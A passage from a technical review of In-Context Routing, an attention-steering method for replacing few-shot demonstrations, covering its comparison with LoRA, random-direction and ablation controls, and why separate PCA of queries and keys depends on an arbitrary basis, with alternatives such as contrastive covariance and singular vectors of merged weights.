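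The same calculation is possible for In-Context Routing on the five source datasets, the only ones where the few-shot prompts contain demonstrations of the target task. These are the gains in percentage points on Llama 2 7B:

| | AGNews | SST-2 | TREC | CSQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 14.0 | 16.6 | 28.0 | 35.6 | 7.6 |
| In-Context Routing | 19.6 | 7.8 | 27.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

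The correlation is 0.06 on Llama 2 7B, 0.42 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.99 on Qwen2.5 7B. Five datasets are too few for a precise estimate, but in the two Llama models the method doesn't seem to help on the same datasets as demonstrations do.

In-Context Routing fails most clearly on CSQA. Demonstrations raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 22.4 to 58.0 per cent, while In-Context Routing reached only 24.8, not far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Lack of data doesn't explain this, because the extraction included 5,000 few-shot prompts from CSQA and the router trained on 5,000 labelled CSQA questions. The model evidently has much of the required knowledge, since it answers far more questions correctly when given demonstrations. None of the vector methods did better than In-Context Routing on this dataset, so the failure isn't specific to steering attention logits. Demonstrations may have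 their decisive effect before the last third of the layers, or through value vectors that a zero-shot prompt lacks.

Accuracy can also rise without the model getting better at the task. On MRPC, one method in the experiments of Woo and colleagues scored exactly 68.4 per cent in every run, and another scored exactly 31.6. These figures add up to 100, as one would expect if the first method always answered "paraphrase" and the second never did. In-Context Routing raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on MRPC from 44.4 to 53.4 per cent, still well below the score for always answering "paraphrase". A change in how often the model answers "paraphrase" could produce this gain without the model recognising paraphrases any better.

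### LoRA and the use of labels

The router learns from labelled answers, so ordinary fine-tuning is the natural baseline. Li and colleagues compared the router with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights. They applied LoRA only to the output head, but it still used two to three times as many trainable parameters as the router.

LoRA and In-Context Routing had nearly equal averages over the twelve datasets. On Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA averaged 80.1 per cent and In-Context Routing 80.2. On Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 67.9 and 68.4. LoRA did better on the source datasets, by 2.0 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama, while In-Context Routing did better on the other datasets, by 1.7 and 1.4 points.

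But LoRA received far fewer labels than the router. Li and colleagues gave it as many examples as an ICL prompt contains in the extraction stage. If each source dataset supplied one prompt's worth of demonstrations, LoRA would have received $20+10+30+25+10 = 95$ labelled examples. The router trained on 25,000 labelled examples, about 260 times that number, and the method also used the labelled demonstrations in the 30,000 extraction prompts. A few-shot prompt for one of these datasets uses between 10 and 30 labelled examples.

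Because the two methods were trained on very different amounts of labeled data, comparing them gives little evidence about which learns better from the same data. LoRA might do much better with 25,000 labels, or it might fit the source datasets more closely and lose accuracy on new ones. Training both methods on 95 examples and on 25,000 would show which of these happens. For users with no labels for a new task, the relevant result is the advantage of one or two points outside the source datasets.

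### Do the extracted directions matter?

A trained router might improve accuracy with almost any set of directions. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced the PIDs of Llama 2 7B with random perpendicular directions and trained a new router. They also varied the number of PIDs. The table adds the zero-shot averages, which they do not show beside these results.

| Directions | In-domain | Near | Far |
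|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot prompt) | 55.4 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| 4 PIDs | 67.8 | 57.5 | 45.6 |
| 8 PIDs | 67.7 | 57.3 | 52.0 |
| 12 PIDs | 53.2 | 54.4 | 43.4 |
| 8 random directions | 63.9 | 48.1 | 46.7 |

Steering along eight PIDs raised accuracy on the source datasets by 12.3 points. Random directions raised it by 8.5 points, so over two thirds of the in-domain gain does not require the PIDs. On the other datasets, random directions left accuracy almost the same as with the zero-shot prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that performance on new tasks depends on the meaningful directions that PCA finds.

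The near out-of-domain results support this conclusion better than the far ones. On the near datasets, steering along four, eight or twelve PIDs beat random directions by at least six points. On the far datasets, four and twelve PIDs both did worse than random directions and worse than no steering, and only eight PIDs improved accuracy. If Li and colleagues chose eight by comparing these same test scores, the far out-of-domain gain is probably somewhat inflated.

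The twelve PIDs include the eight that work, so the poor result with twelve cannot be due to a lack of useful directions. A router with twelve directions could match the one with eight by setting the four extra weights to zero. It didn't learn to do so, which suggests that training outcomes vary a good deal. Li and colleagues report that twelve directions also gave less stable results across runs.

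The far datasets are small, which adds to the uncertainty. CB has 56 test items and COPA has 100, so the gains of 8.9 and 5 points with eight PIDs come from five items each. Even without any variation in training, the average over the four far datasets has a standard error of about 2 points. A difference of 5 points is suggestive, but establishing it would take more test items and several training runs.

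### Random directions also weaken the intervention

Replacing the PIDs with random directions changes more than their orientation. Take any vector $x$ in $d$ dimensions and a random set of $d$ perpendicular directions. The squared projections of $x$ onto these directions add up to $\lVert x\rVert^2$, sometimes called the energy of $x$. By symmetry, each direction holds the same share on average. For a matrix $U$ with $r$ random perpendicular columns, this gives

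$$\mathbb E\,\lVert U^\top x\rVert^2 = \frac{r}{d}\,\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

Eight random directions in 4,096 dimensions would hold on average $8/4096$, or about 0.2 per cent, of the energy. PCA instead selects the directions with the greatest variance. If the eight PIDs held 20 per cent of the energy of both queries and keys, spread evenly, the products in the correction would typically be about 100 times as large as with random directions. The router could not fully compensate for that difference, because tanh limits every weight to between −1 and 1.

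Steering along random directions could still shift attention noticeably. If each coordinate of the queries and keys had a typical size of 1, the product along one random pair would also have a typical size of about 1. That is similar to an ordinary logit between unrelated vectors, because the correction is not divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. A shift of this size fits the gain of 8.5 points on the source datasets. But the experiment cannot separate two explanations for the PIDs' better results on new tasks. The PIDs may carry a general ICL pattern, or they may be directions along which the model's queries and keys are large enough for steering to have a strong effect.

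*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports the same weakness in the random control for its experiment on removing a subspace from the residual stream. A random subspace holds only about $k/d$ of the residual stream's squared length, while the subspace under study holds much more. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of removing a particular direction from the effect of removing any direction the model uses heavily. The experiment also used only one random subspace, so repeating the training could not show how much results vary between random subspaces.

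### Fairer controls

The simplest fix is to keep the random directions but match the strength of the correction. *Prior Directions* (2026) rescales every control edit to the same length as the edit it is compared with, so only their directions differ. For In-Context Routing, one could measure the typical size of $\Delta A$ with the PIDs and with random directions, then multiply the random correction by the ratio of the first to the second before training the router.

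Another option is to draw random directions from the part of the space that the model uses most. *SteerCheck* (2026) does this for steering vectors in the residual stream, using the span of the eight leading principal components. For the PIDs, the span would need more than eight dimensions, because eight random directions within the same eight dimensions would span the same subspace. Eight random directions from the span of the leading 64 components would hold more energy than fully random ones without being the leading components themselves.

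*SteerCheck* also randomises signs. Many steering vectors are averages of paired differences, and giving each difference a random sign removes their common direction. This would not work for uncentred PCA of the shifts that demonstrations cause. PCA finds the principal directions of a sum of terms $s_is_i^\top$, one for each shift $s_i$, and flipping signs leaves every term unchanged because $(-s_i)(-s_i)^\top = s_is_i^\top$.

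Comparing directions at matched strength shows whether orientation matters, but not whether the useful orientation is related to demonstrations. Testing that would require training routers on the control directions suggested earlier, from zero-shot prompts, shuffled-label prompts and Wikipedia text. If the zero-shot or Wikipedia directions did as well on new tasks, extracting directions from few-shot prompts would be unnecessary. Each control would need several random draws or training runs to show how much the results vary.

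### Layers, demonstrations and source tasks

Li and colleagues also varied many other parts of the method on Llama 2 7B. The first row of the table gives the standard version, with eight PIDs, five demonstrations per class, and the correction applied in the last third of the layers. Each other row changes one part.

| Change | In-domain | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 57.3 | 52.0 |
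| Correction in the first third of layers | 40.6 | 47.7 | 41.0 |
| Correction in the middle third | 60.3 | 56.3 | 37.3 |
| Correction in all layers | 48.6 | 41.4 | 40.2 |
| Three demonstrations per class | 62.1 | 52.4 | 48.8 |
| Seven demonstrations per class | 66.8 | 56.9 | 50.2 |
| Demonstrations similar to the test input | 67.3 | 55.0 | 49.4 |
| Extraction and training on three tasks | 65.2 | 58.7 | 45.4 |
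| Extraction on three tasks, training on five | 57.9 | 56.7 | 45.4 |
| No confidence term | 67.2 | 58.6 | 46.5 |
| No penalty on weights | 66.7 | 52.9 | 50.0 |
| No penalty on gates | 67.8 | 55.3 | 42.1 |
| Weights spread evenly over directions | 53.9 | 50.5 | 45.5 |
| Gates spread evenly over heads | 54.4 | 53.3 | 45.3 |

Steering in the first third of the layers lowered in-domain accuracy to almost 15 points below the zero-shot level. Li and colleagues suggest that the softmax amplifies small errors in early attention, which then spread through the later layers. They describe the correction in the last third as a "high-level readout reweighting". Function vectors, by contrast, lose most of their effect in late layers. The late-layer result fits the idea that In-Context Routing mainly changes how the model turns what it has already computed into an answer. The version that steers all layers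 again failed because of training, since its router could have learned to close the gates in the earlier layers.

The choice of demonstrations made a smaller difference. Demonstrations similar to the test input gave nearly the same in-domain accuracy as randomly chosen ones, but accuracy on new tasks was two to three points lower. Li and colleagues infer that varied examples are better for finding general directions. It is harder to explain why three demonstrations per class gave an in-domain accuracy of 62.1 per cent, below the 63.9 per cent reached with random directions. Either the quality of the PIDs depends strongly on a few extra demonstrations, or differences of this size can arise between training runs.

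The experiments with different source tasks show more clearly that the directions matter. In one experiment, Li and colleagues extracted PIDs from AGNews, SST-2 and TREC but trained the router on all five datasets. The router had the same training data as in the standard version and the random-direction control, and only the directions differed. Directions from three tasks gave 57.9 per cent in-domain and 45.4 per cent on the far datasets, compared with 67.7 and 52.0 per cent for directions from all five. Both sets of directions come from PCA, so a difference in energy is less likely to explain the gap here than in the comparison with random directions.

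However, the same experiment is evidence against the idea that a few tasks are enough to find a general pattern. If they were, directions from a topic task, a sentiment task and a question-type task should also have worked for CSQA and PIQA. But adding those two datasets to the router's training reduced accuracy on AGNews from 86.4 to 65.0 per cent, slightly below its zero-shot score, which Li and colleagues attribute to conflicting training signals. The three-task directions also did worse than random ones outside the near datasets.

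When both extraction and training used only three tasks, the near average was 58.7 per cent, slightly better than with five, but the far average fell below the zero-shot level. The method improved accuracy on the far datasets only when the source tasks included CSQA and PIQA. Both use lettered answers, as do three of the four far datasets, so the gain could come from learning to handle answer letters. However, CREAK, the far dataset without lettered answers, also improved, from 52.8 to 56.4 per cent.

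Removing either the confidence term or the gate penalty from the loss hardly changed in-domain accuracy but eliminated the gain on the far datasets. Much of the drop on the far datasets came from CB, where accuracy fell from 46.4 to 17.9 per cent without the gate penalty, a difference of 16 items.

Spreading the weights evenly over the PIDs, while keeping their overall size, brought in-domain accuracy below the zero-shot level. The gains therefore depend on how the router combines the PIDs for each input, which it learned to do from labelled answers.

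### Follow-up work

None of the later papers that discuss In-Context Routing independently replicates it. Woo and colleagues come closest, following the same evaluation protocol on the same twelve datasets, but they leave In-Context Routing out of their experiments. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Attention-Patching averaged 80.7 per cent, compared with 73.5 for zero-shot prompts and 78.6 for few-shot prompts. On Gemma 2 27B, it averaged 87.3 per cent, compared with 82.2 for zero-shot and 87.9 for few-shot prompts.

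These results show that a change inside the model can replace demonstrations on such benchmarks. But Attention-Patching fits a separate patch for each task, using 25 labelled examples per class, so the results do not show whether one set of directions works for many tasks. Unlike Li and colleagues, Woo and colleagues also tested longer answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Attention-Patching raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct from 51.4 to about 70 per cent, the same accuracy as with many demonstrations in the prompt.

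A separate line of work steers attention along directions in the keys without training a router. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, want a model to pay more attention to passages that the user has marked. They record the keys of the same words in three settings: alone, with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one. In some heads, the change from an irrelevant to a relevant question moves the keys in a consistent direction. From these recordings, their method finds a subspace associated with relevance for each head. If $P$ is the projection onto that subspace, it replaces the key $k$ of each marked token with $k + gPk$, which adds

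$$\frac{g\,q^\top Pk}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

to the attention logit. This is a low-rank correction like the one in In-Context Routing, and it outperformed strong baselines on tests of prompt highlighting. The result supports the general idea that attention can be steered usefully along a few extracted directions. But the user decides which tokens deserve attention, whereas In-Context Routing has to work this out from the test input. An adaptive version also keeps separate subspaces for different tasks and mixes them according to the last token's query, rather than relying on one shared set.

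In *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, Zhang and Ma (2026) point out that accuracy alone cannot show that a model selects a suitable procedure for each task. They trained small transformers on number problems that shared a prompt format but differed in which statistical method worked best. They counted a model as routing only if its preferred method changed with the type of problem, stayed the same when only the wording or layout changed, and responded to targeted edits of its activations. A model with 306 million parameters closed 81 per cent of the gap between using the best single method throughout and choosing the best method for each problem.

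The evidence that In-Context Routing adapts to the task does not yet meet this standard. Li and colleagues found that the directions the router relies on for MR are similar to those for SST-2 and TREC, and that the directions for COPA and AI2SciE are similar to those for CSQA and PIQA. They interpret this as a distinction between classification and reasoning. However, MR shares its template with SST-2, and the four reasoning datasets all use lettered answers, so a router that responded only to the format could produce the same pattern. Testing the router on SST-2 rewritten as multiple-choice questions with lettered answers would distinguish the two explanations.

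## Can queries and keys be analysed separately?

In-Context Routing finds query directions with one PCA and key directions with another. But attention depends only on the dot products of queries with keys, and very different sets of queries and keys can have the same dot products. We therefore learn little about attention from the directions in which queries vary most, unless we also know the keys' components along them.

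### Different vectors, same attention

Take any invertible matrix $A$ of the right size for a head. Replace every query $q$ with $Aq$ and every key $k$ with $A^{-\top}k$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $A$'s transpose. Then

$$(Aq)^\top(A^{-\top}k) = q^\top A^\top A^{-\top}k = q^\top k.$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's attention pattern can be written using only the merged matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$, without referring to queries or keys. For any invertible matrix $A$, multiplying $W_Q$ by $A$ and $W_K$ by $A^{-\top}$ changes the basis of the queries and keys, but $A$ cancels out of the merged matrix. Every logit therefore stays the same, and so does everything the model computes from it.

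PCA, however, gives different results before and after the change. If the queries have covariance $C_q$, the new queries have covariance $AC_qA^\top$, which can have quite different eigenvectors. With $A = C_q^{-1/2}$, the new queries vary equally in every direction, so PCA finds no dominant direction.

The size of this freedom depends on how the model encodes position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier theorem about attention without positional encoding. Under that theorem, two sets of query and key weights that make a layer compute the same function differ only by such a change in each head and by the order of the heads, apart from rare special cases. The theorem still holds if the model adds sinusoidal position vectors to the input.

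Rotary encoding removes most of the freedom to change basis. If $R$ is the rotation for the distance between two tokens, the dot product of query and key is $q^\top Rk$. After the change of basis it is $q^\top A^\top RA^{-\top}k$, and $A$ cancels only if $A^\top$ commutes with $R$. Tran and colleagues prove that the only remaining changes rotate each coordinate pair within itself and scale both its coordinates by the same factor. In a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters in $A$ from 16,384 to 128, an angle and a scale factor for each of the 64 pairs.

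For some purposes, this freedom is too limited to matter. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates a model's internal vectors to make the model easier to compress, but does not apply these rotations to queries and keys because rotary encoding allows only one angle per pair. For PCA, the scale factors are the main problem, because scaling a pair changes its variance and can reorder the principal directions. Rotating a pair turns its query and key directions together without changing their variances.

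### A four-dimensional example

Suppose a head has four dimensions, and rotary encoding rotates coordinates 1 and 2 as one pair and coordinates 3 and 4 as another. The coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in both the queries and the keys. We then multiply the first pair of every query by 10 and the second pair by 0.1, and multiply the first pair of every key by 0.1 and the second pair by 10.

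| Coordinate | Query variance before | Query variance after | Key variance before | Key variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 400 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3 | 300 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 200 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

The query (2, 1, 1, 1) and the key (1, 2, 1, −1) have a dot product of $2+2+1-1 = 4$. Multiplying the query's first two coordinates by 10 and its last two by 0.1, and dividing the key's coordinates by the same factors, gives (20, 10, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 10, −10). Their dot product is still 4. This rescaling leaves the dot product unchanged at every distance between the tokens, because both coordinates of a rotated pair have the same factor. Scaling coordinate 1 alone would not preserve it at every distance. After a quarter turn, coordinate 1 of the query is multiplied by coordinate 2 of the key, and the factors no longer cancel.

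Before the change, the top two principal directions are coordinates 1 and 2 for both queries and keys. Afterwards they are still coordinates 1 and 2 for the queries, but coordinates 3 and 4 for the keys. The share of key variance in coordinates 1 and 2 has fallen from 70 per cent to 0.02 per cent, although the head behaves exactly as before. A correction built from the new directions would multiply coordinates 1 and 2 of the query by coordinates 3 and 4 of the key, which the head never does.

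The product of the two covariance matrices gives a more reliable ranking. Under the change of basis, $C_qC_k$ becomes $AC_qC_kA^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. In the example, they are 16, 9, 4 and 1 before and after. If queries and keys are independent with mean zero and there is no rotary encoding, these eigenvalues add up to the average squared dot product. Unlike the variance of queries alone, they therefore measure how much each direction can contribute to differences in attention.

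### Grouped keys and normalisation

Grouped-query attention restricts the changes further. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) explains that scaling all the queries in a group requires scaling their shared key by the inverse factor. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) derives the corresponding rule for rotations. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has $8 \times 64 = 512$ free scale factors, compared with 2,048 if every query head had its own key. Comparisons between query heads in the same group are therefore safer, because no permitted change can reverse which of two heads varies more along a coordinate pair.

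Comparisons between groups remain arbitrary. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that multiplying all of a head's queries by a number and dividing its keys by the same number leaves its attention scores exactly unchanged, even with rotary encoding. This rescaling alone can change the Principal ICL Directions, because PCA on joined vectors gives more weight to heads with longer queries.

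Some models, including Qwen 3, normalise each query and key to a fixed size before comparing them, so making all of a head's queries longer has no effect. But normalisation usually ends by multiplying every coordinate by a learned gain. Multiplying the query gains of one pair by 10 and dividing its key gains by 10 still leaves all logits unchanged, so the freedom to rescale mostly moves from the weight matrices to the gains. None of the three models in the In-Context Routing experiments uses this kind of normalisation.

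### Does training settle on one basis?

A defender of separate PCA can reply that a trained model has one particular $W_Q$ and $W_K$. In-Context Routing extracts its directions from these weights and applies them to the same weights, so it doesn't matter that other weights would compute the same function.

Training also doesn't choose the basis at random. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, study quantities that stay constant under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. If a linear network multiplies its input by $UV^\top$, for example, $U^\top U - V^\top V$ never changes from its initial value. The merged matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ is a product of the same kind, so without rotary encoding the constant quantity is

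$$W_QW_Q^\top - W_KW_K^\top.$$

With rotary encoding, the squared size of each coordinate pair's rows in $W_Q$ minus the squared size of its rows in $W_K$ stays constant under gradient flow. If training starts from small weights of similar size, this difference stays close to zero, so gradient flow would not produce the lopsided weights of the four-dimensional example. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also favours balance, because the sum of two squared sizes with a fixed product is smallest when they are equal.

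Real training differs from gradient flow. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* reports that, under every standard optimiser, versions of a transformer that compute the same function can train differently. The basis therefore depends on the starting weights and the optimiser as well as on what the model computes.

The reply shows that the Principal ICL Directions are well defined for a given model, but not that they are the directions along which the model matches queries with keys. Even when $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are balanced, the variance of a query coordinate also depends on how much the residual stream varies along the direction that the coordinate reads, so it need not match the variance of the corresponding key coordinate.

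A direct test would be to rescale the coordinate pairs of Llama 2 7B, then repeat the extraction and train a new router. Scaling by powers of two would avoid nearly all rounding error, so the rescaled model would give the same answers as the original. If the results of In-Context Routing then changed by more than they ordinarily vary between training runs, its success would depend partly on how training happened to split scale between $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

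### Pairing by rank and multiplying across heads

In-Context Routing pairs the $m$-th query direction with the $m$-th key direction only because each ranks $m$-th in its own PCA. Suppose a model's queries vary most with topic and then with sentiment, while its keys vary most with sentiment and then with topic. Pairing by rank would match the query's topic direction with the key's sentiment direction. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a slightly different sample of prompts could also swap their order and change the pairs.

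The router can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of a pair, but it cannot form new pairs. Li and colleagues could remove this limit by replacing the diagonal matrix of eight weights with a full $8 \times 8$ matrix. In Llama 2 7B, the router would then have to set 704 weights for each input instead of 88.

The correction also combines queries and keys from different heads. Each direction covers the joined vectors of all 32 heads, so one can split it into 32 blocks. For query direction $u_m$ and key direction $w_m$,

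$$(u_m^\top q_i)(w_m^\top k_j) = \sum_{g=1}^{32}\sum_{h=1}^{32}(u_{m,g}^\top q_{i,g})(w_{m,h}^\top k_{j,h}).$$

Only 32 of these 1,024 terms combine a query and a key from the same head. The other 992 multiply one head's query by another head's key, which the original model never does.

Li and colleagues describe the correction as a change to the rule for comparing vectors, from $q^\top k$ to $q^\top Mk$ with

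$$M = I + U_q\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)\,U_k^\top.$$

For joined vectors, however, $q^\top k$ is the sum of the dot products of all 32 heads. The model never uses this sum, because each head applies the softmax to its own logits. The correction therefore adds a new matching rule to every head, although the formula looks like a small adjustment to an existing one. In-Context Routing did improve accuracy over zero-shot prompts, but a new rule can be useful even if the model itself doesn't match queries with keys along these pairs of directions, so the improvement is weak evidence that it does.

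### Contrastive covariance

A joint analysis can start from the products of queries and keys. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this for one feature and one head at a time:

1. Choose a feature on which the query and key may match, such as the class of a sentence.
2. For each query $q$, take a positive key that matches it on this feature and a negative key that does not, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
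3. Average the matrix $qk^\top$ over all positive pairs to get $C^+$ and over all negative pairs to get $C^-$.
4. Compute the difference $\Delta C = C^+ - C^-$ and its singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$.

The leading columns of $U$ are the feature's directions among the queries, and those of $V$ are its directions among the keys. Lee and colleagues estimate the feature's rank, the number of dimensions it occupies, by counting how many of the largest singular values it takes for their squares to reach 99 per cent of the total. Contrastive PCA subtracts one covariance from another for the same kind of vector, so it cannot show which query direction goes with which key direction.

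The diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ add up to the average difference in dot product between matching and non-matching pairs:

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C) = E[q^\top k \mid +] - E[q^\top k \mid -].$$

The toy head that labels complaints as "bar" shows how the method works. Its query is $(z, 1)$, where $z$ is 1 for a complaint and −1 for a pleasant remark. A label from the same class has the key $(z, 1)$, and a label from the other class has $(-z, 1)$. If both classes are equally common, then

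$$C^+ = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^- = \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference has rank one and isolates the complaint coordinate. Comparing label tokens with ordinary words that have the same first coordinate would isolate the second coordinate instead. Standard PCA on the queries missed this second coordinate. Contrastive covariance can find it because the method does not subtract the means and the keys differ along that coordinate.

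### Testing the method on a known answer

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single attention heads trained on an artificial task. Each head receives 16 vectors with 32 dimensions. Every vector contains two hidden codes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and one of ten labels. The head also receives a vector that contains the codes of one of the 16 but not its label, and it must find the matching vector and return its label. The codes have lengths $r_1$ and $r_2$, and their entries are random signs in one version of the task and random Gaussian numbers in another.

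Let $E_1$ be the matrix that writes $z_1$ into the 16 vectors, and $F_1$ the matrix that writes it into the selecting vector. To study $z_1$, each positive key has the same $z_1$ as the query, each negative key has a different one, and both have the same randomly chosen $z_2$. The terms involving $z_2$ then cancel. For random signs, the average of $z_1z_1^\top$ over matching pairs is the identity matrix. Over non-matching pairs it is $-I/(2^{r_1}-1)$, because all possible codes add up to zero. If the keys ignore the labels, this gives

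$$\Delta C = \frac{2^{r_1}}{2^{r_1}-1}\; W_QF_1E_1^\top W_K^\top.$$

This matrix has rank $r_1$ as long as the head keeps all $r_1$ dimensions of the code. In the experiments, the method recovered the correct ranks when both codes fitted into the head together. With a three-sign code, for instance, the projected queries and keys formed the eight corners of a cube, and queries lay close to keys with the same code.

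To test whether the head uses these directions, the researchers swapped the components of the key it should attend to with those of another key in the recovered subspaces. Swapping the components for both codes moved all the attention to the other key. Swaps in random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention. They had a larger effect when the two codes nearly filled the head, because a random subspace of that size contains most of the key.

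The method failed when $r_1+r_2$ exceeded the number of dimensions in the head. The head then stored the codes in superposition, packing more features into its dimensions than it could keep perpendicular. The first code's part of the query also interacted with the second code's part of the key, and the recovered ranks were wrong. Superposition could seriously hinder the search for shared directions, because a head that contributes to many tasks may need to match more features than it has dimensions. Lee and colleagues leave open how often this happens in real models.

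The artificial task also showed that the researcher's choice of feature may not match the model's. In the Gaussian version, heads with enough room treated each number in a code as a separate feature, although the contrast defined the whole code as a single feature.

### Categories and boxes in language models

Lee and colleagues then studied two kinds of matching in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One kind occurs in filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruit. The researchers wrote 2,000 prompts with at least five items per category and chose the three heads that attended most selectively to the requested items.

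The other kind of matching occurs when a prompt lists the object in each of nine boxes, followed by a question about which box contains a particular object, such as the jam. A head can find the box by order, attending to the second box if the jam was the second object. It can also use the object's identity, attending to the box mentioned with jam, which Lee and colleagues call the lexical mechanism. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30 per cent of the time.

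| Feature | Positive keys | Negative keys | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five categories | Items in the requested category | Other items | 1 |
| Order | The box in the same place in the list as the object asked about | The other boxes | Usually 2 or 3 |
| Identity of the object | The box of the object asked about | The box of a different object, named in an altered question | Usually 9 or 10 |

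The ranks for order and identity levelled off as the number of objects in the prompts grew, so they aren't simply a count of the objects. The order directions also worked for objects the researchers had not asked about during extraction.

To test causal effects, Lee and colleagues again swapped components between keys, using 1,000 new prompts for each kind of matching. Swapping the five category directions moved much more attention to items from the wrong category than swapping five random directions, but some attention stayed on the correct items. In the box prompts, swapping either the order or the identity component moved part of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same rank had a negligible effect. They also ran these swaps on Qwen 3 4B, but the ranks in the table are only for Llama.

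These swaps are better evidence about query-key matching than an intervention on the residual stream, because they change only some components of the keys and their effect on attention is measured directly. The task also resembles in-context learning, since the model has to learn from the prompt which box goes with which object. The small ranks fit the idea that matching uses few dimensions.

Ordinary PCA applied directly to these heads' queries and keys captured the order information in its first few components. But it did not show how many dimensions the order feature occupied or where the identity feature was. A method that keeps only the leading directions could therefore capture one of the two mechanisms and miss the other.

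Lee and colleagues studied categories and boxes separately and did not test whether the two tasks use the same directions. One could extend the method to few-shot prompts by treating the labels of demonstrations from the test input's class as positive keys and other labels as negative keys. This would give a $\Delta C$ for each task. Principal angles between the tasks' query directions, and separately between their key directions, would then show how much the tasks share. A further test would swap the components found in sentiment prompts between the keys of a topic prompt. The method's main drawback is that researchers have to decide in advance which features to look for, which PCA does not require.

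### How much of a logit do the features explain?

Since a logit is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues can divide it among features. They project the query $q$ onto the order directions to get $q_{\text{order}}$, then project what remains onto the identity directions to get $q_{\text{id}}$. Whatever is left is $q_\perp$. The logit for a key $k$ is then

$$\frac{q^\top k}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{q_{\text{order}}^\top k}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \frac{q_{\text{id}}^\top k}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \frac{q_\perp^\top k}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

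If the two subspaces overlap, the division assigns the overlap to whichever feature comes first. In the example shown, object identity contributed more to the logits than order did, but it also had more dimensions. Part of the logits remained unexplained, so the head also used information that neither feature captured. The division also revealed partial errors, in which the order component favoured one wrong box and the identity component favoured another.

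This calculation still depends on the basis. Under a change of basis, $\Delta C$ becomes $A\,\Delta C\,A^{-1}$. Its rank and trace stay the same, but its singular values and vectors can change, and so can the result of a perpendicular projection. For example, suppose the feature's query direction is (1, 1), with the two coordinates coming from different rotary pairs. The query (2, 0) and the key (1, 0) have a dot product of 2. Projecting the query onto the feature gives (1, 1), which accounts for half of that dot product. If we scale the query coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the key coordinates by 0.1 and 10, the dot product stays the same, but the feature direction becomes (10, 0.1) and the projection accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the dot product.

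A projection that uses the key directions as well would avoid this problem. If $U$ and $V$ contain the feature's query and key directions, one can replace $UU^\top$ with

$$P = U(V^\top U)^{-1}V^\top,$$

provided that $V^\top U$ is invertible. After a change of basis, $P$ becomes $APA^{-1}$, so $k^\top Pq$ stays the same. Researchers could use this form to check whether the shares of a logit that they report depend on how training happened to scale the queries and keys.

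### Singular vectors of the weights

Other methods avoid the choice of basis by working directly with the merged matrix. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, apply singular value decomposition to each head's merged query-key matrix, with the biases included. Leaving out the biases, the decomposition splits the dot product for tokens $i$ and $j$ into

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_Kx_j = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(a_r^\top x_i)(b_r^\top x_j),$$

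where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual streams and each $a_r$ is paired with one $b_r$. A head with 128 dimensions has at most 128 terms. Since $A$ never appears, changing the basis of the queries and keys cannot reorder them.

$\sigma_r$ depends only on the weights, so a large value may belong to a direction that hardly occurs in actual text. To learn which terms matter for a task, Ahmad and colleagues therefore multiply each $\sigma_r$ by a number between 0 and 1 and train these numbers to reproduce the model's predictions while keeping as many as possible near zero. They do the same for the matrices that carry values and for the feed-forward layers. Their three tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, choosing between "he" and "she", and completing a range of years with a later year. In the name task, only a small subset of the directions in the heads known to copy names contributed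 meaningfully.

The training selects terms for one task at a time, so it doesn't by itself test whether different tasks use the same terms. But the set of terms to select from is the same for every task, so reuse would be easy to measure by training the numbers on each of several few-shot tasks and counting the terms that each pair of tasks shares. Models with rotary encoding would need an extra step, because their merged matrix is $W_Q^\top RW_K$, so its singular vectors change with the distance between tokens.

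Lee and colleagues consider Franco and Crovella's 2025 paper on "attention-causal communication" perhaps the closest work to their own. Franco and Crovella also look for low-rank structure in attention heads, and keep the parts that have a causal role in a circuit, a set of connected components that perform a task. A causal role in one circuit shows that the model uses the structure there, but showing reuse would require finding that the same structure also has a causal role in the circuits for other tasks.

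### Learning pairs of features

Much of the variation in queries and keys has almost no effect on attention, even when it changes the logits. If the highest logit is 0, lowering another token's logit from −10 to −20 changes that token's attention weight by less than 0.00005, but PCA still counts the variation in its key.

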